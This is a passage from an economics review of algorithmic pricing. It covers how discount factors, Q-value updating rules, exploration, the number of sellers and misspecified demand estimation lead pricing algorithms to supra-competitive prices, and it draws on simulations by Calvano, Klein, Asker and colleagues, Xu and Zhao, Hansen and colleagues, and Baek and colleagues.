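In the simulations so far, both sellers set their prices at the same time. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learners take turns, as in Maskin and Tirole's model, so that each price lasts for two periods. The sellers sell identical goods that cost nothing to produce, and they choose among seven prices from 0 to 1. Total sales are 1 − p, where p is the lower price. Each program sees only its rival's current price. Its update adds together its profit in the period when it moves, δ times its profit after the rival has replied, and δ² times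 the value of its own next move.

At a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, 667 of 1,000 pairs reached a collusive equilibrium, 241 of them at the monopoly price of 0.5. When Klein varied δ, the programs consistently learned the competitive price of the one-shot game at low values. Average profit rose with δ but collapsed when δ was very close to 1, which Klein attributes to old estimates getting too much weight in that range.

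The programs also play better when they are less far-sighted. As δ increases, both programs are best responding to each other in a smaller share of pairs, and their average profit falls relative to what a best response would earn. Higher prices at high δ therefore come with more mistakes, which fits the evidence from the prisoner's dilemma.

Klein reports no upturn at low δ. The coarse price grid may partly explain this, because it makes undercutting obviously profitable. If both sellers charge 1/3, each earns 0.111, and a seller who cuts to 1/6 earns 0.139, or 25% more. The comparable gain in the example from Calvano and colleagues' market was 0.6%. An impatient program can easily miss a 0.6% gain while its rival is experimenting, but is much less likely to miss a 25% gain.

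The coarse grid makes competition harder to measure. With these seven prices, both sellers charging 1/6 is a competitive outcome, yet each then earns 0.069, more than half of the 0.125 it would earn under monopoly.

### Demand that rises and falls

When demand varies, the discount factor can affect the timing of high prices as well as their average level. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) analyzed collusion when demand changes randomly. Undercutting is most tempting in a boom, when there are more customers to win, but the punishment comes later, in periods of average demand. Sellers too impatient to sustain the monopoly price in a boom may still be able to sustain a lower price.

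Two sellers offer identical goods and have no costs. Each period, either 100 or 200 customers arrive with equal probability, and every customer will pay up to 1. The sellers know the number of customers before they set their prices and use a grim trigger. At any discount factor δ above about 0.57, they can charge 1 in both booms and slumps. At δ = 0.55, they can still charge 1 in a slump, but the highest sustainable price in a boom is about 0.79. At that price, undercutting gains a seller 78.6, and the punishment costs it an average of 64.3 per period, for a discounted total of 78.6. Below δ = 0.5, they cannot sustain any price above zero.

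*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025) tests whether Q-learners show this pattern when both sellers receive information about demand from the same third party. It runs 1,000 sessions per setting and focuses on discount factors (δ) of 0.96 and 0.66. In the November 2025 version, prices rise with demand when δ is high. When δ is low, prices are lower in booms and higher in slumps. Near δ = 0.5, prices are competitive and do not respond to demand.

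An earlier version, from May 2025, instead reported that prices at high δ were constant across demand states. Either result is compatible with patient collusion, because the monopoly price may or may not rise with the number of customers. It stays at 1 in the example above, but it would rise if customers were also willing to pay more in a boom. Both versions report prices above the competitive level at high δ.

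Ye's results imply that market data are harder to interpret at intermediate values of δ. A competition authority that saw sellers cut prices in their busiest periods might conclude that they were competing hard, when they were colluding as much as δ allowed. A cap on δ in this range would also help customers who buy in booms more than those who buy in slumps.

### Programs without a numerical discount factor

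A cap on the discount factor δ cannot constrain learning methods that don't use one. An average-reward algorithm, for example, aims to maximize long-run average profit per period, so it gives profit in the distant future as much weight as profit today. Frick (2026) trained pricing algorithms of this type and found punishments that made a one-period deviation unprofitable in 36% of simulations. The figure was more than 95% for the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues at δ = 0.95, but Frick's result still shows that removing the discount factor does not make a program short-sighted. A rule would have to specify the objective, for instance by requiring the program to maximize only current profit.

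A large language model acting as a seller can be given its discount factor in its instructions. In a 2026 test, language-model sellers told that δ was 0 settled at the competitive price in 10 runs, while those told that it was 0.95 settled about 22% above it. The stated discount factor clearly affected their prices. But setting δ = 0 in a Q-learner removes future profit from the calculation, whereas a language model told that δ is 0 could in principle still take future profit into account. Ten runs are also too few to rule out occasional failures to settle at the competitive price.

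### The results together

| Study | Market | Discount factors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Two sellers of similar goods, simultaneous prices | Range from 0 to nearly 1 | Profit gain of 0.85 at 0.95 and 0.16 at 0.35, with a small upturn below that |
| Kasberger and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma with three rewards | 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 | Cooperation of 38–60% at 0.95 and 0–3% at 0.5 under standard exploration |
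| Klein | Two sellers of identical goods, alternating prices | Low values to nearly 1 | Competitive at low δ, profit rising with δ, collapse near 1 |
| Ye | Two Q-learning sellers who observe demand shocks | About 0.5 to 0.99 | Prices rise with demand at high δ, fall with demand at low δ and are competitive near 0.5 |
| Frick | Average-reward pricing algorithms | None | Punishment makes a one-period deviation unprofitable in 36% of simulations |
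| Language-model test | Sellers told their discount factor in words | 0 and 0.95 | Competitive at 0, about 22% above competitive at 0.95 |

In all the studies that vary δ, prices or cooperation are much lower at low values than at 0.95. In both Calvano and colleagues' study and the prisoner's dilemma, the decline starts while collusion is still theoretically possible, so a moderate cap on δ may work better than the critical discount factor suggests. This extra benefit arises because the programs fail to find workable collusive strategies, which a more capable learner might find. Most of the evidence comes from programs that store their estimates in a table. Kasberger and colleagues cite Hettich (2021) as finding that neural networks produce outcomes comparable to those in Calvano and colleagues' study, but similar outcomes at the baseline would not guarantee the same response to a lower δ.

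The studies give no consistent safe value for δ. At δ = 0.75, the same type of program cooperates in 31% of rounds when the reward is 48 but almost never when it is 40. There is also less evidence about full myopia (δ = 0) than about low δ. The lowest value tested in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.5. Only one set of Q-learning simulations clearly extends down to zero, and in it the profit gain increases slightly as δ approaches zero.

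## Why short-sighted Q-learners can still settle on high prices

A myopic program ignores the future cost of a price war, but it still has to learn that undercutting is profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated two sellers whose programs put no weight on future profit and had no memory, so neither could deter the other with a threat. The sellers' prices still ended up much closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one.

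The sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 per unit. In each round, customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 10, and sellers that tie split the sale. The monopoly price is therefore 10. Each program chooses among 100 evenly spaced prices from 0.01 to 10, and on this grid the competitive prices are 2.03 and 2.13. The learning rate is 0.1. Every price starts with a random value between 10 and 20, but a seller can earn at most 8 in a round. Whatever price a program charges, it earns less than that price's value, so the value falls and another price becomes the best-rated one. The program therefore tries the whole grid without exploring at random.

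Asker and colleagues compared two ways of revising the table. Under asynchronous updating, which is what ordinary Q-learning does, a program revises only the value of the price it has just charged:

new value = 0.9 · old value + 0.1 · profit earned

Under perfect synchronous updating, the program applies the same formula to all 100 prices, using the profit each would have earned against the rival's actual price. It therefore needs the rival's price, its firm's costs and the demand for the product.

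All 100 runs with synchronous updating ended at a price of 2.13 after about 105 rounds. Across 100 runs with asynchronous updating, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. A shared price of 8.34 gives a profit gain of about 0.79, close to the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues found for far-sighted programs with memory. The asynchronous programs had all stopped changing their prices after 4,600 rounds, which would take only 16 days for sellers who reprice every five minutes.

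A further comparison, on a grid of 25 prices, separates the effects of memory and foresight when updating is asynchronous. The average final price was 8.33 for myopic programs (δ = 0) without memory, 8.73 for myopic programs that could see last period's prices, and 9.83 for programs with the same memory and a δ of 0.95. The highest competitive price on that grid is 2.51. For programs with memory, the increase over that price at δ = 0 was therefore about 85% of the increase at δ = 0.95.

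### How the trap closes

A version of the market with only four prices shows what goes wrong. If both sellers have the values in the third column below, both charge 9.

| Price | Profit if the rival charges 9 | Value now | Value after 5 rounds, asynchronous | Value after 5 rounds, synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.5 | 3.80 | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.82 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.65 |
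| 3 | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.12 |

Cutting the price to 7 would earn the program 5 instead of 3.5. But the value of 7 in its table is only 3.00, because the last time it charged 7, its rival charged 5 and made the sale. Asynchronous updating changes only the value of the price the program charges, so the value of 7 stays at 3.00 while the program charges 9. The value of 9 falls from 3.80 towards 3.50 but stays above 3.00, so both sellers keep charging 9 forever.

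Under synchronous updating, the program also calculates each round that a price of 7 would have earned 5. After five rounds, 7 has the highest value and both sellers switch to it. Twelve rounds later they cut their price to 5 and stay there, since a further cut to 3 would earn 1 instead of 1.5.

The program in this example has already tried the price cut that would now be profitable, but at a time when it was not. The same is true in the full simulations. Every value starts at 10 or more, and two sellers who share the market can earn at most 4 each, so a program cannot settle on a price until all the other values have fallen below 4. A value that starts at 15 takes about 13 rounds without a sale to fall that far. The records that keep prices high are therefore out of date. In the case that Chica and colleagues analyze, by contrast, every value starts at zero and the sellers have never tried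 the cut.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022), a shorter paper by the same three economists, follows one run to its end. The first seller's program only revised its values downwards until round 1,119, when a price earned more than its recorded value for the first time. The two sellers then happened to match prices 22 times before they settled on a price of 8.89 in round 1,645.

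The high starting values probably also explain why the final prices are so high. A program always charges its best-rated price, so the values in its table fall more or less together. Two sellers can settle permanently on a price once their shared profit at that price exceeds every other value in both tables. The values drop below 3, the shared profit at a price of 8, long before they reach 0.065, the shared profit at 2.13, so the sellers have a chance to settle on a high price before a low one.

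Asker and colleagues also prove that the contrast between synchronous and asynchronous updating holds for other kinds of demand and for programs with memory. With δ = 0 and perfect synchronous updating, the value of each price converges to the profit it would earn against the price the rival has settled on. Only a best reply can then keep the highest value, so sellers can settle only on a competitive price. With asynchronous updating, any price on the grid can become permanent if the starting values favor it.

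The guarantee for synchronous updating requires δ = 0. When Asker and colleagues gave synchronous programs a memory and a δ of 0.95, the median price was 6.25. Such a program can calculate what another price would have earned this round, but it must also add an estimated value for the situation that other price would have led to, and it may never reach that situation to check the estimate.

### Exploration, sloping demand and more sellers

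One obvious way to correct out-of-date records is to try old prices again. Asker and colleagues let the asynchronous programs explore at random for 10,000 rounds, then stopped exploration and waited for prices to settle. In the version with the least exploration, the chance of a random price in round k was 1/k, and the median final price was 8.03. This is unsurprising, because those chances add up to about ten random choices spread over 100 possible prices. The median fell to 4.15 in the version with the most exploration, where each program made roughly 4,400 random choices.

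They conclude that exploration has only limited success. That describes light exploration well, but heavy exploration removed about two-thirds of the price increase. Heavy exploration would be expensive in a live market, though, because the program was still choosing at random 40% of the time when exploration stopped.

Heavy exploration may not prevent high prices, because the rival is exploring too. Against a rival that picks its price at random from the whole range, a price of 6 makes the sale 40% of the time and earns 1.6 on average, more than any other price. So a program that learns while its rival is exploring learns to charge too much. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, report that Lambin (2024) found supra-competitive prices in a model of this kind, where programs only explore at first and then stop exploring.

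Asker and colleagues lowered prices more by giving the programs a little economic knowledge than by having them explore. They added the rule that a seller never sells less by charging less. If a program sells nothing at 7, it would have sold nothing at any higher price either, so it can lower the values of all those prices at once. If it sells half a unit at 7, it would have sold at least half a unit at 5, so it can raise the value of 5 if that value is too low to fit. The rule requires no information about the rival or about how strongly customers respond to prices. With it, the median final price was 2.13 and the highest was 3.84.

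The rule helps keep sellers from entering the trap but does not free those already in it. In the four-price example, selling half a unit at 9 implies a profit of at least 2.5 at a price of 7. The table value for 7 is already 3.00, so the rule changes nothing. It works earlier, when each round without a sale lowers the values of all the higher prices together. The rule is also less reliable when goods are similar but not identical. In that version, final prices had a median of 2.89 and a maximum of 9.60, compared with a competitive price of 2.53.

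Adding sellers brings prices down as well:

| Number of sellers | Identical goods: median price | Identical goods: runs above the competitive level | Similar goods: median price | Similar goods: competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.39 | 100% | 8.59 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 71.5% | 6.37 | 2.43 |
| 5 | 2.03 | 12.1% | 2.43 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.1% | 2.43 | 2.33 |

Settling on a high price is harder with more sellers because more of them have to arrive at the same price by accident, and each gets a smaller share when they do. Five sellers of identical goods at a price of 8.34 would earn 1.27 each. A seller could put a higher value on any price above 3.27 at which it had recently been the only one to make a sale.

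With three sellers, myopic programs charged much lower prices than far-sighted ones. Asker and colleagues found a median price of 9.17 for three asynchronous programs with δ = 0.95, against 2.84 for three myopic ones. The far-sighted programs also had a memory and a coarser grid, so δ may not account for the whole gap. Still, myopic programs seem to get stuck on high prices mainly in markets with two or three sellers.

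### Quantities and securities

The trap can arise even if the cheapest seller doesn't take all the customers. It may also explain why Waltman and Kaymak's myopic, memoryless programs, which chose quantities instead of prices, produced less than the competitive output.

Asker and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a market where the price is 10 minus total output and each unit costs 2. The competitive price is 4.67 and the monopoly price is 6. Synchronous programs always settled at the competitive price. Asynchronous programs settled between 5.24 and 6.42, with a median of 5.84. Prices above 6 are hard to explain as collusion, because both sellers would earn more by producing slightly more.

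Securities markets provide another example, since many market makers use algorithms to quote the prices at which they will trade. Xu and Zhao report that Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2026) attribute high prices among such algorithms to a failure to learn the competitive price, and find that additional uncertainty makes learning harder. Xu and Zhao class these algorithms as memoryless. Algorithms without memory cannot learn to punish rivals, however much weight they put on future profit, so the study is better evidence about the effect of missing memory than about the effect of δ = 0.

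### Why Calvano and colleagues found almost competitive prices

Calvano and colleagues also used asynchronous updating, but their programs' average profit gain fell to 0.16 at δ = 0.35 and stayed small as δ fell to zero. The myopic programs of Asker and colleagues had a typical gain of about 0.79. At least three differences between the simulations could explain the gap.

The first is the amount of exploration. Calvano and colleagues' programs explored at random for a long time, while those in Asker and colleagues' main experiment did no random exploration. Without it, a program returns to an old price only if the values it assigns to all other prices have fallen below the value of that one, which stops happening once both sellers have settled on the same price.

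Starting values matter less when the programs explore more. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, starting values had almost no influence after the programs finished exploring. In Asker and colleagues' simulations, the random starting values determined the price at which the two sellers met, which then became permanent.

Product differentiation has a subtler effect. Asker and colleagues' similar-goods market is exactly as sensitive to price differences as Calvano and colleagues' market, and its median price was still 8.59. But its prices range up to 10, and a seller who charges 1 more than its rival keeps less than 2% of their combined sales. Calvano and colleagues' prices run only from 1.43 to 1.97, so a seller charging the highest price against a rival charging the lowest still keeps about 10%. Trying a price when the rival is charging less therefore lowers that price's recorded value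 by less in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

The narrow range also limits what programs can learn wrongly from an experimenting rival. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the best grid price against a rival that sets prices at random is about 1.58, only 7% above the competitive price. In Asker and colleagues' market with identical goods, it is 6, almost three times the competitive price. Once exploration fades, programs in Calvano and colleagues' market therefore have much less to unlearn than those in Asker and colleagues' market.

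Asker and colleagues varied exploration and product differentiation separately, and neither change produced competitive prices. They do not report results for the combination of heavy exploration, similar goods and a narrow range of prices, which would match Calvano and colleagues' setup most closely. Exploration is probably the most important of the three, since varying it changed prices a lot, while varying product differentiation hardly changed them. The small upturn that Calvano and colleagues found near δ = 0 may be a mild form of the same learning failure.

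### A low discount factor shortens the unlearning

If the problem is that exploration stops too soon, it matters how long it would have to continue. Xu and Zhao study this for two memoryless Q-learners in a class of games that includes price competition with identical goods. Like Asker and colleagues, they find that without exploration, any price that both sellers charge can become permanent, at any δ. But if both sellers keep exploring with a small constant probability, the long-run share of time they spend at any price other than the competitive one falls to zero as that probability shrinks.

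The proof compares how easily the sellers leave each resting point. At any shared price above the competitive one, one experiment by one seller can start a chain of moves towards the competitive price. Both sellers would have to experiment at almost the same time to leave the competitive price for good. If each experiments once in a million rounds, their experiments coincide about once in a trillion rounds.

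Prices fall to the competitive level in cycles. One seller undercuts, the other loses its sales and undercuts in turn, and the price falls until it earns less than its recorded value. Both programs then abandon the low price and jump back to a high one. Each cycle lowers the recorded value of the low prices that a program charged for a while and then abandoned. After enough cycles, no price above the competitive one has a high enough recorded value for either program to choose it.

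Future profit interferes with this process, as Xu and Zhao show by splitting the update into two parts. The change in the value Q of the price just charged is

α(1 − δ) · [profit now/(1 − δ) − Q] + αδ · [best Q − Q]

The first part pulls Q towards what the price would be worth if it earned the same profit forever. The second part pulls Q up towards the highest value in the table. This second part is zero when the program charges its best-rated price, so it only has an effect when the program experiments with other prices.

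In the four-price market, with δ = 0.8 and α = 0.1, suppose both sellers have settled on 9. Charging 9 is worth 3.5/(1 − 0.8) = 17.5. Earlier price wars have lowered the value of charging 3 to 6, and a seller who charged 3 forever and made every sale would earn a discounted total of 5. One program then experiments with 3 and earns 1. The first part of the update lowers the value of 3 by 0.02, and the second part raises it by 0.92.

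A value of 6.90 is too high for a program that settles on 3, but not for one that charges 3 once and then returns to 9, which is worth 1 + 0.8 · 17.5 = 15. The next time 3 becomes the best-rated price, it will earn less than its value, so the program will abandon it and jump back to a higher price. Each unprofitable experiment can therefore undo some of the unlearning from earlier price wars. For a myopic program, the discounted future term is always zero, so experiments cannot inflate values in this way.

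Xu and Zhao approximate the whole process as a random walk. The sellers start L steps away from the competitive price. Each period they take a step towards it with probability p, take a step away with probability q, and otherwise stay where they are. The expected time to arrive is

T = L/(p − q) + [q/(p − q)²] · [(q/p)^L − 1]

or L(L + 1)/(2p) if p and q are equal. Time here is measured in the average interval between one seller's experiments, so T is roughly the number of experiments that each seller makes.

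With 20 steps to go, the expected time is about 180 if p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, 840 if both are 0.25, and about 99,500 if p = 0.2 and q = 0.3. When backward steps are more likely than forward ones, the expected time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

A higher δ makes both things worse. It reduces α(1 − δ), so each price war wears the values down more slowly and L is larger. It also raises αδ, which makes experiments more harmful and increases q relative to p. Xu and Zhao estimated L, p and q from simulations with 100 prices. Their fitted equations imply roughly these times at a learning rate of 0.1:

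| δ | Steps (L) | Forward chance (p) | Backward chance (q) | Experiments needed per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 570 |
| 0.50 | 13 | 0.054 | 0.061 | 2,700 |
| 0.75 | 37 | 0.063 | 0.077 | 580,000 |
| 0.80 | 52 | 0.065 | 0.080 | 19 million |

Raising δ from 0.25 to 0.5 multiplies the time by about 5, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 multiplies it by more than 200. Xu and Zhao call this growth super-exponential. If one round in 100 is an experiment and the sellers reprice every five minutes, the times in the table come to about six and a half months at δ = 0.25, two and a half years at 0.5 and 550 years at 0.75, which would make high prices at 0.75 permanent in practice.

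Faster unlearning is thus another way a low δ can lower prices where punishment is impossible. Xu and Zhao saw a similar effect in a prisoner's dilemma without memory. Cutting δ from 0.99 to 0.01 substantially reduced cooperation, except where defecting had only a slightly higher payoff than cooperating.

The owner of a myopic program still has to be patient. Extending the fitted equations to δ = 0 gives about 250 experiments per seller, compared with about ten in the Asker and colleagues test with the fewest experiments. Their test with the most had far more than 250, but the experiments came so close together that sellers had no time to adjust between them, and then the experiments stopped. Xu and Zhao assume experiments so rare that prices settle after each one.

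The kind of exploration matters as well as the amount. If at least one of the two sellers never tries unprofitable prices, forward steps remain more likely than backward ones even when αδ is large. This restriction cuts the longest time Xu and Zhao recorded from about 6 billion experiments to about 140,000. Changing the learning rate has a less consistent effect. At δ = 0.75, as α falls, the time to reach the competitive price first rises, then drops sharply, then rises again.

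### Collusion or bad software?

Xu and Zhao call these outcomes algorithmic collusion, which they define as any expected payoff above the competitive one. Asker and colleagues say that the prices in their simulations fit no economic definition of collusion. Chica and colleagues agree with Asker and colleagues, and connect the problem to Rothschild's work from 1974. Rothschild showed that a single seller who does not know the demand for its product may settle permanently on the wrong price, even if it experiments optimally, because it learns only about the prices it charges. A seller without rivals can therefore make this mistake, so the mistake itself can hardly be collusion.

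Customers pay the same high price whether it comes from collusion or from a failure to learn, which is the best argument for calling both collusion. But the distinction affects the choice of remedy. Setting the discount factor δ to 0 removes the motive for collusion. It only makes learning failure easier to correct, and the correction still depends on more exploration or a better update rule.

A firm also probably wouldn't tolerate a program that learns this badly. When both sellers charge 8.34, each earns 3.17 per round, but a manager who overrode the program and charged 8.24 would earn 6.24 per round until the rival reacted. Asker and colleagues say that even a simple shopkeeper infers from today's sales what other prices would bring in, and they expect real pricing programs to fall between the asynchronous and synchronous extremes.

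A locked-in price may also not last when a program faces an unfamiliar rival. Asker and colleagues trained pairs of asynchronous programs with δ = 0.95 in simulation, and prices averaged 9.08. When they then matched programs from different pairs without further learning, the average price fell to about 4.7. They did not run this test on myopic programs, but those have the same weakness. If two of them had locked in at different prices, the higher-priced one would lose every sale until it changed its price.

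A firm may earn more by keeping a worse pricing program. With identical goods, two sellers using asynchronous programs end at a price of about 8.1, and each earns about 3.06 per round. If either switches to perfect synchronous updating, the price for both ends at 2.13 and each earns about 0.06. Asker and colleagues note that a seller therefore never gains by choosing the better program, whatever its rival uses. With similar goods, choosing the better program leaves the seller strictly worse off.

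The four-price example shows how this could deter an owner from correcting the program. If one seller cuts its price from 9 to 7, it earns 5 instead of 3.5. After two rounds without a sale, the rival's value for 9 has fallen from 3.50 to 2.84, below the 3.00 recorded for 7, so the rival moves to 7 as well. From then on each earns 2.5, except in two isolated rounds when the rival goes back to 9. The cut gains the seller 3 in total over the first two rounds, then costs it 1 in nearly every later round. A memoryless program cannot plan a punishment, but the changes in its table after a price cut have much the same effect on the seller who cut.

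An owner who understood this and chose to leave the program at 9 would be relying on the link between today's price and the rival's later prices, which is how Harrington defines collusion. Only the owner would be looking ahead, since the program would still be myopic. Asker and colleagues stress that choosing a poor algorithm independently is different from agreeing with a rival to choose one, so a cartel law that requires an agreement might not cover the owner's choice.

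## Short-sighted sellers that misjudge demand because they ignore rivals

Many pricing programs fit a demand curve to the seller's own past prices and sales, rather than keeping a table of Q-values, and charge the price that would earn the most if that curve were right. Such a program is myopic, and because it doesn't track rivals' prices, it cannot punish a price cut. It can still end up at the monopoly price, because a demand curve that leaves out the rival can be systematically wrong.

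In the same linear market, seller 1 sells 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂ units. Suppose both sellers experiment with prices of 0.75 and 0.85, each half the time, and happen to charge the same price in three periods out of four. When seller 1 charges 0.75, its rival's price averages 0.775 and seller 1 sells 0.6375 units. When it charges 0.85, the rival's price averages 0.825 and seller 1 sells 0.5625. Seller 1 infers that raising its price by 0.1 reduces its sales by 0.075 units, when the reduction would be 0.1 if the rival's price stayed fixed.

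The demand curve that fits these sales is 1.2 − 0.75p, and the best price on that curve is 0.8, the middle of the range the seller is already testing. Its rival reaches the same conclusion, so both stay at 0.8. But if one seller cut its price to 0.7 while the other stayed at 0.8, it would earn 0.49 instead of 0.48.

More generally, let b be the average difference in the rival's price when a seller's own price is higher by 1. The seller then estimates that each unit of price costs it 1 − 0.5b units of sales. On a straight demand curve, a price p is the most profitable one if sales equal p times that estimate. When both sellers charge p, each sells 1 − 0.5p, so they settle where

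1 − 0.5p = (1 − 0.5b)p, or p = 1/(1.5 − 0.5b)

| Rival's movement (b) | Estimated sales lost per unit of price | Settled price | Profit gain (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.571 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.727 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The discount factor δ does not appear in the formula, so lowering it cannot help. Trying lower prices does not help either if the rival's experiments keep moving in step with the seller's. Like the Q-value trap, this is a learning failure, but here the seller tests lower prices all the time and misreads the results, rather than relying on an outdated record of a price cut.

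*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) connects this bias to conjectural variation, an idea economists have discussed since the 1920s. A seller with a conjectural variation of 0.5 believes its rival will match half of any price change. Critics have objected that such beliefs are arbitrary. In the paper's model, no seller holds this belief, but the faulty regression makes each one price as if it did.

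### How prices come to move together

The formula takes b as given, but it is harder to tell whether sellers with no contact would produce a high b. In *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015) studied two sellers who repeatedly fit a demand curve that leaves out the rival's price. They recount that some people in revenue management had conjectured that such monopoly models may account for the effects of competition anyway.

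Where prices settle depends on what the sellers already know, according to the summary in Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*. If each seller knows how strongly its own price affects its sales and estimates only the height of its demand curve (its sales when both prices are zero), prices converge to the competitive level. If each knows the height and estimates only the slope, they converge to the monopoly price. In the linear market, the known height would be 1. When both sellers charge the same price, a line from that height to a seller's sales at that price shows how its sales change as both prices move together. The line has a slope of −0.5, so the best price along it is 1, the monopoly price.

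If the sellers must estimate both, the final price depends on the starting prices and can be above or below the competitive one. Cooper and colleagues proved this by constructing, for each target price, a short history after which the sellers keep charging that price. The proof shows which prices can last, but not which ones sellers would reach from ordinary starting prices.

Hansen and colleagues let the programs choose which prices to test, using a bandit algorithm (a method for finding the best of several options by trial) called UCB, or upper confidence bound. For each price, UCB takes the average profit so far and adds a bonus that is larger for prices it has rarely tried. It then charges the price with the highest total. UCB gives up some current profit to learn, so it isn't strictly myopic, but it has no discount factor δ to lower and doesn't plan for what rivals will do. A lone seller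 using it is certain to find its best price eventually.

Suppose two sellers in the linear market each choose between prices of 0.7 and 1, and sales contain no randomness. UCB first tries each price once. If the sellers try them in opposite orders, each records a profit of 0.56 at the low price, when it undercuts its rival, and 0.35 at the high price, when it is undercut. Because the two programs now have identical records and follow the same rule, they choose the same price in every later period and never undercut each other again. Each seller's average profit at the low price falls towards 0.455, the profit when both charge 0.7, while its average at the high price rises towards 0.5. Hansen and colleagues prove that in this noiseless setting the two prices match from the third period on, and that the share of periods at the low price shrinks to zero.

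Random variation in sales can break the pattern by giving the programs different records. The simulations ran for two million periods and used 91 prices, with a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. The comparison algorithm, ε-greedy, charges a random price 1% of the time and otherwise charges the price with the highest average profit.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price, UCB | UCB runs with prices within one cent | Median price, ε-greedy |
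|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 4% | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 0.41 |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% | 0.41 |

UCB programs keep prices above the competitive level unless profits are very noisy. By the paper's formulas, a ratio of 1 allows random swings of up to 1 in each period's profit, while the monopoly profit is only 0.192. At that ratio, the median price was still 60% above the competitive level. The ε-greedy programs, which experiment randomly and independently, kept prices close to 0.40 at every noise level.

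Hansen and colleagues also paired a UCB seller with one that instantly matched its price, and both charged what a monopolist using UCB would charge. But the UCB seller did not misjudge demand, because a price cut wins few customers from a rival that matches it instantly.

Hansen and colleagues' evidence from real markets is suggestive at best. They examined Amazon prices for 830 products and found that the correlation between the top two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and near 1. Products with steadier demand, judged by how evenly new reviews arrived, had more strongly correlated prices, and their top two sellers charged more relative to the other sellers. This pattern fits the simulations, but they could not observe the sellers' algorithms or costs, and a shared supplier raising its prices would also make two sellers' prices move together.

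### Correlation without correlated experiments

The bias can arise even when sellers experiment independently at the start. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, simulated sellers who first charge independent random prices and then stop experimenting. After that, each seller refits its demand curve to its whole history every period and charges the best price on that curve. One of their test markets is the linear market used here.

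Suppose that both sellers have experimented in a narrow range around 0.5, which is below the competitive price. Because they experimented independently, each seller's first fitted curve has the right slope, and both raise their prices to 0.625, the best reply to a rival at 0.5. Each period at the new level then adds an observation that pairs a higher price with a higher rival price, and these observations gradually outweigh the early experiments. The fitted curve tilts towards 1 − 0.5p, and both sellers' prices rise to the monopoly price of 1.

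If the sellers had started around 0.8, the first fitted curve would have led both to cut their prices to 0.7. This joint cut also biases the curve, so the price slowly rises again. It stops at 0.8, the average of past prices, because no further joint movement adds to the bias there. At that point b is 0.5, which matches the formula.

Baek and colleagues prove that this is the general pattern when both sellers start from the same average price, experiment very little and then run for a long time. If that average is between the competitive and monopoly prices, prices stay there. Otherwise they move to the monopoly price (or the highest price allowed, if that is lower). If the sellers start from different averages, final prices are above the competitive level whenever each seller's average is above its best reply to the other's, or each is below it. At least a quarter of possible starting pairs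 meet this condition.

Sellers that start near the competitive price often still end up well above it. In one set of 2,500 runs, both sellers experimented around 0.66, just below the competitive price of 0.667. Prices stayed near the competitive level in about a quarter of the runs and rose close to 1 in the rest. Wider experiments at the start lower final prices, because they give each seller more variation in its own price that is unrelated to the rival's.

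Baek and colleagues then simulated 801 representative rental homes in Boston, each priced by its own program, using demand estimates from earlier research on rental markets. They started rents at levels from 20% below to 30% above the competitive level, and for most of these starting levels, the median rent ended above the competitive level. Rents had already risen above it after five rounds of repricing. The simulation uses the rents Boston tenants paid as the competitive benchmark, so it can't show whether real rents are already above the competitive level.

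The omitted-rival bias persists even with 801 sellers because it only requires prices to move in the same direction, whereas the Q-value trap mostly disappears in markets with many sellers.

### Evidence that prices return to the competitive level

Several common methods do find the competitive price. Baek and colleagues report that Bichler and co-authors (2024) proved this for a class of bandit algorithms that choose prices at random and favor those that have earned more. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) lists studies in which sellers reach the competitive price when they all use versions of gradient descent, moving their prices in small steps towards higher profit. Memoryless Q-learners also reach it if they keep exploring for long enough, as described earlier.

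Wu and Zeevi study sellers who fit a demand curve that leaves out the rival's price but who never entirely stop experimenting. If the experiments shrink over time, as they should for a lone seller, prices settle at a level that differs from run to run. Prices ended above the competitive level in most simulations where both sellers shrank their experiments at the same rate. When one seller kept experimenting much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level and no run ended near the monopoly price.

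The reason is that b equals the shared movement of the two prices divided by the variation in the seller's own price. A seller who varies its price far more than its rival does has a b close to zero, so it estimates demand correctly and charges the best reply. The seller who experiments less usually keeps a biased estimate and loses profit in every period. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than the other, until both run experiments that never shrink. They prove that prices then converge to the competitive level.

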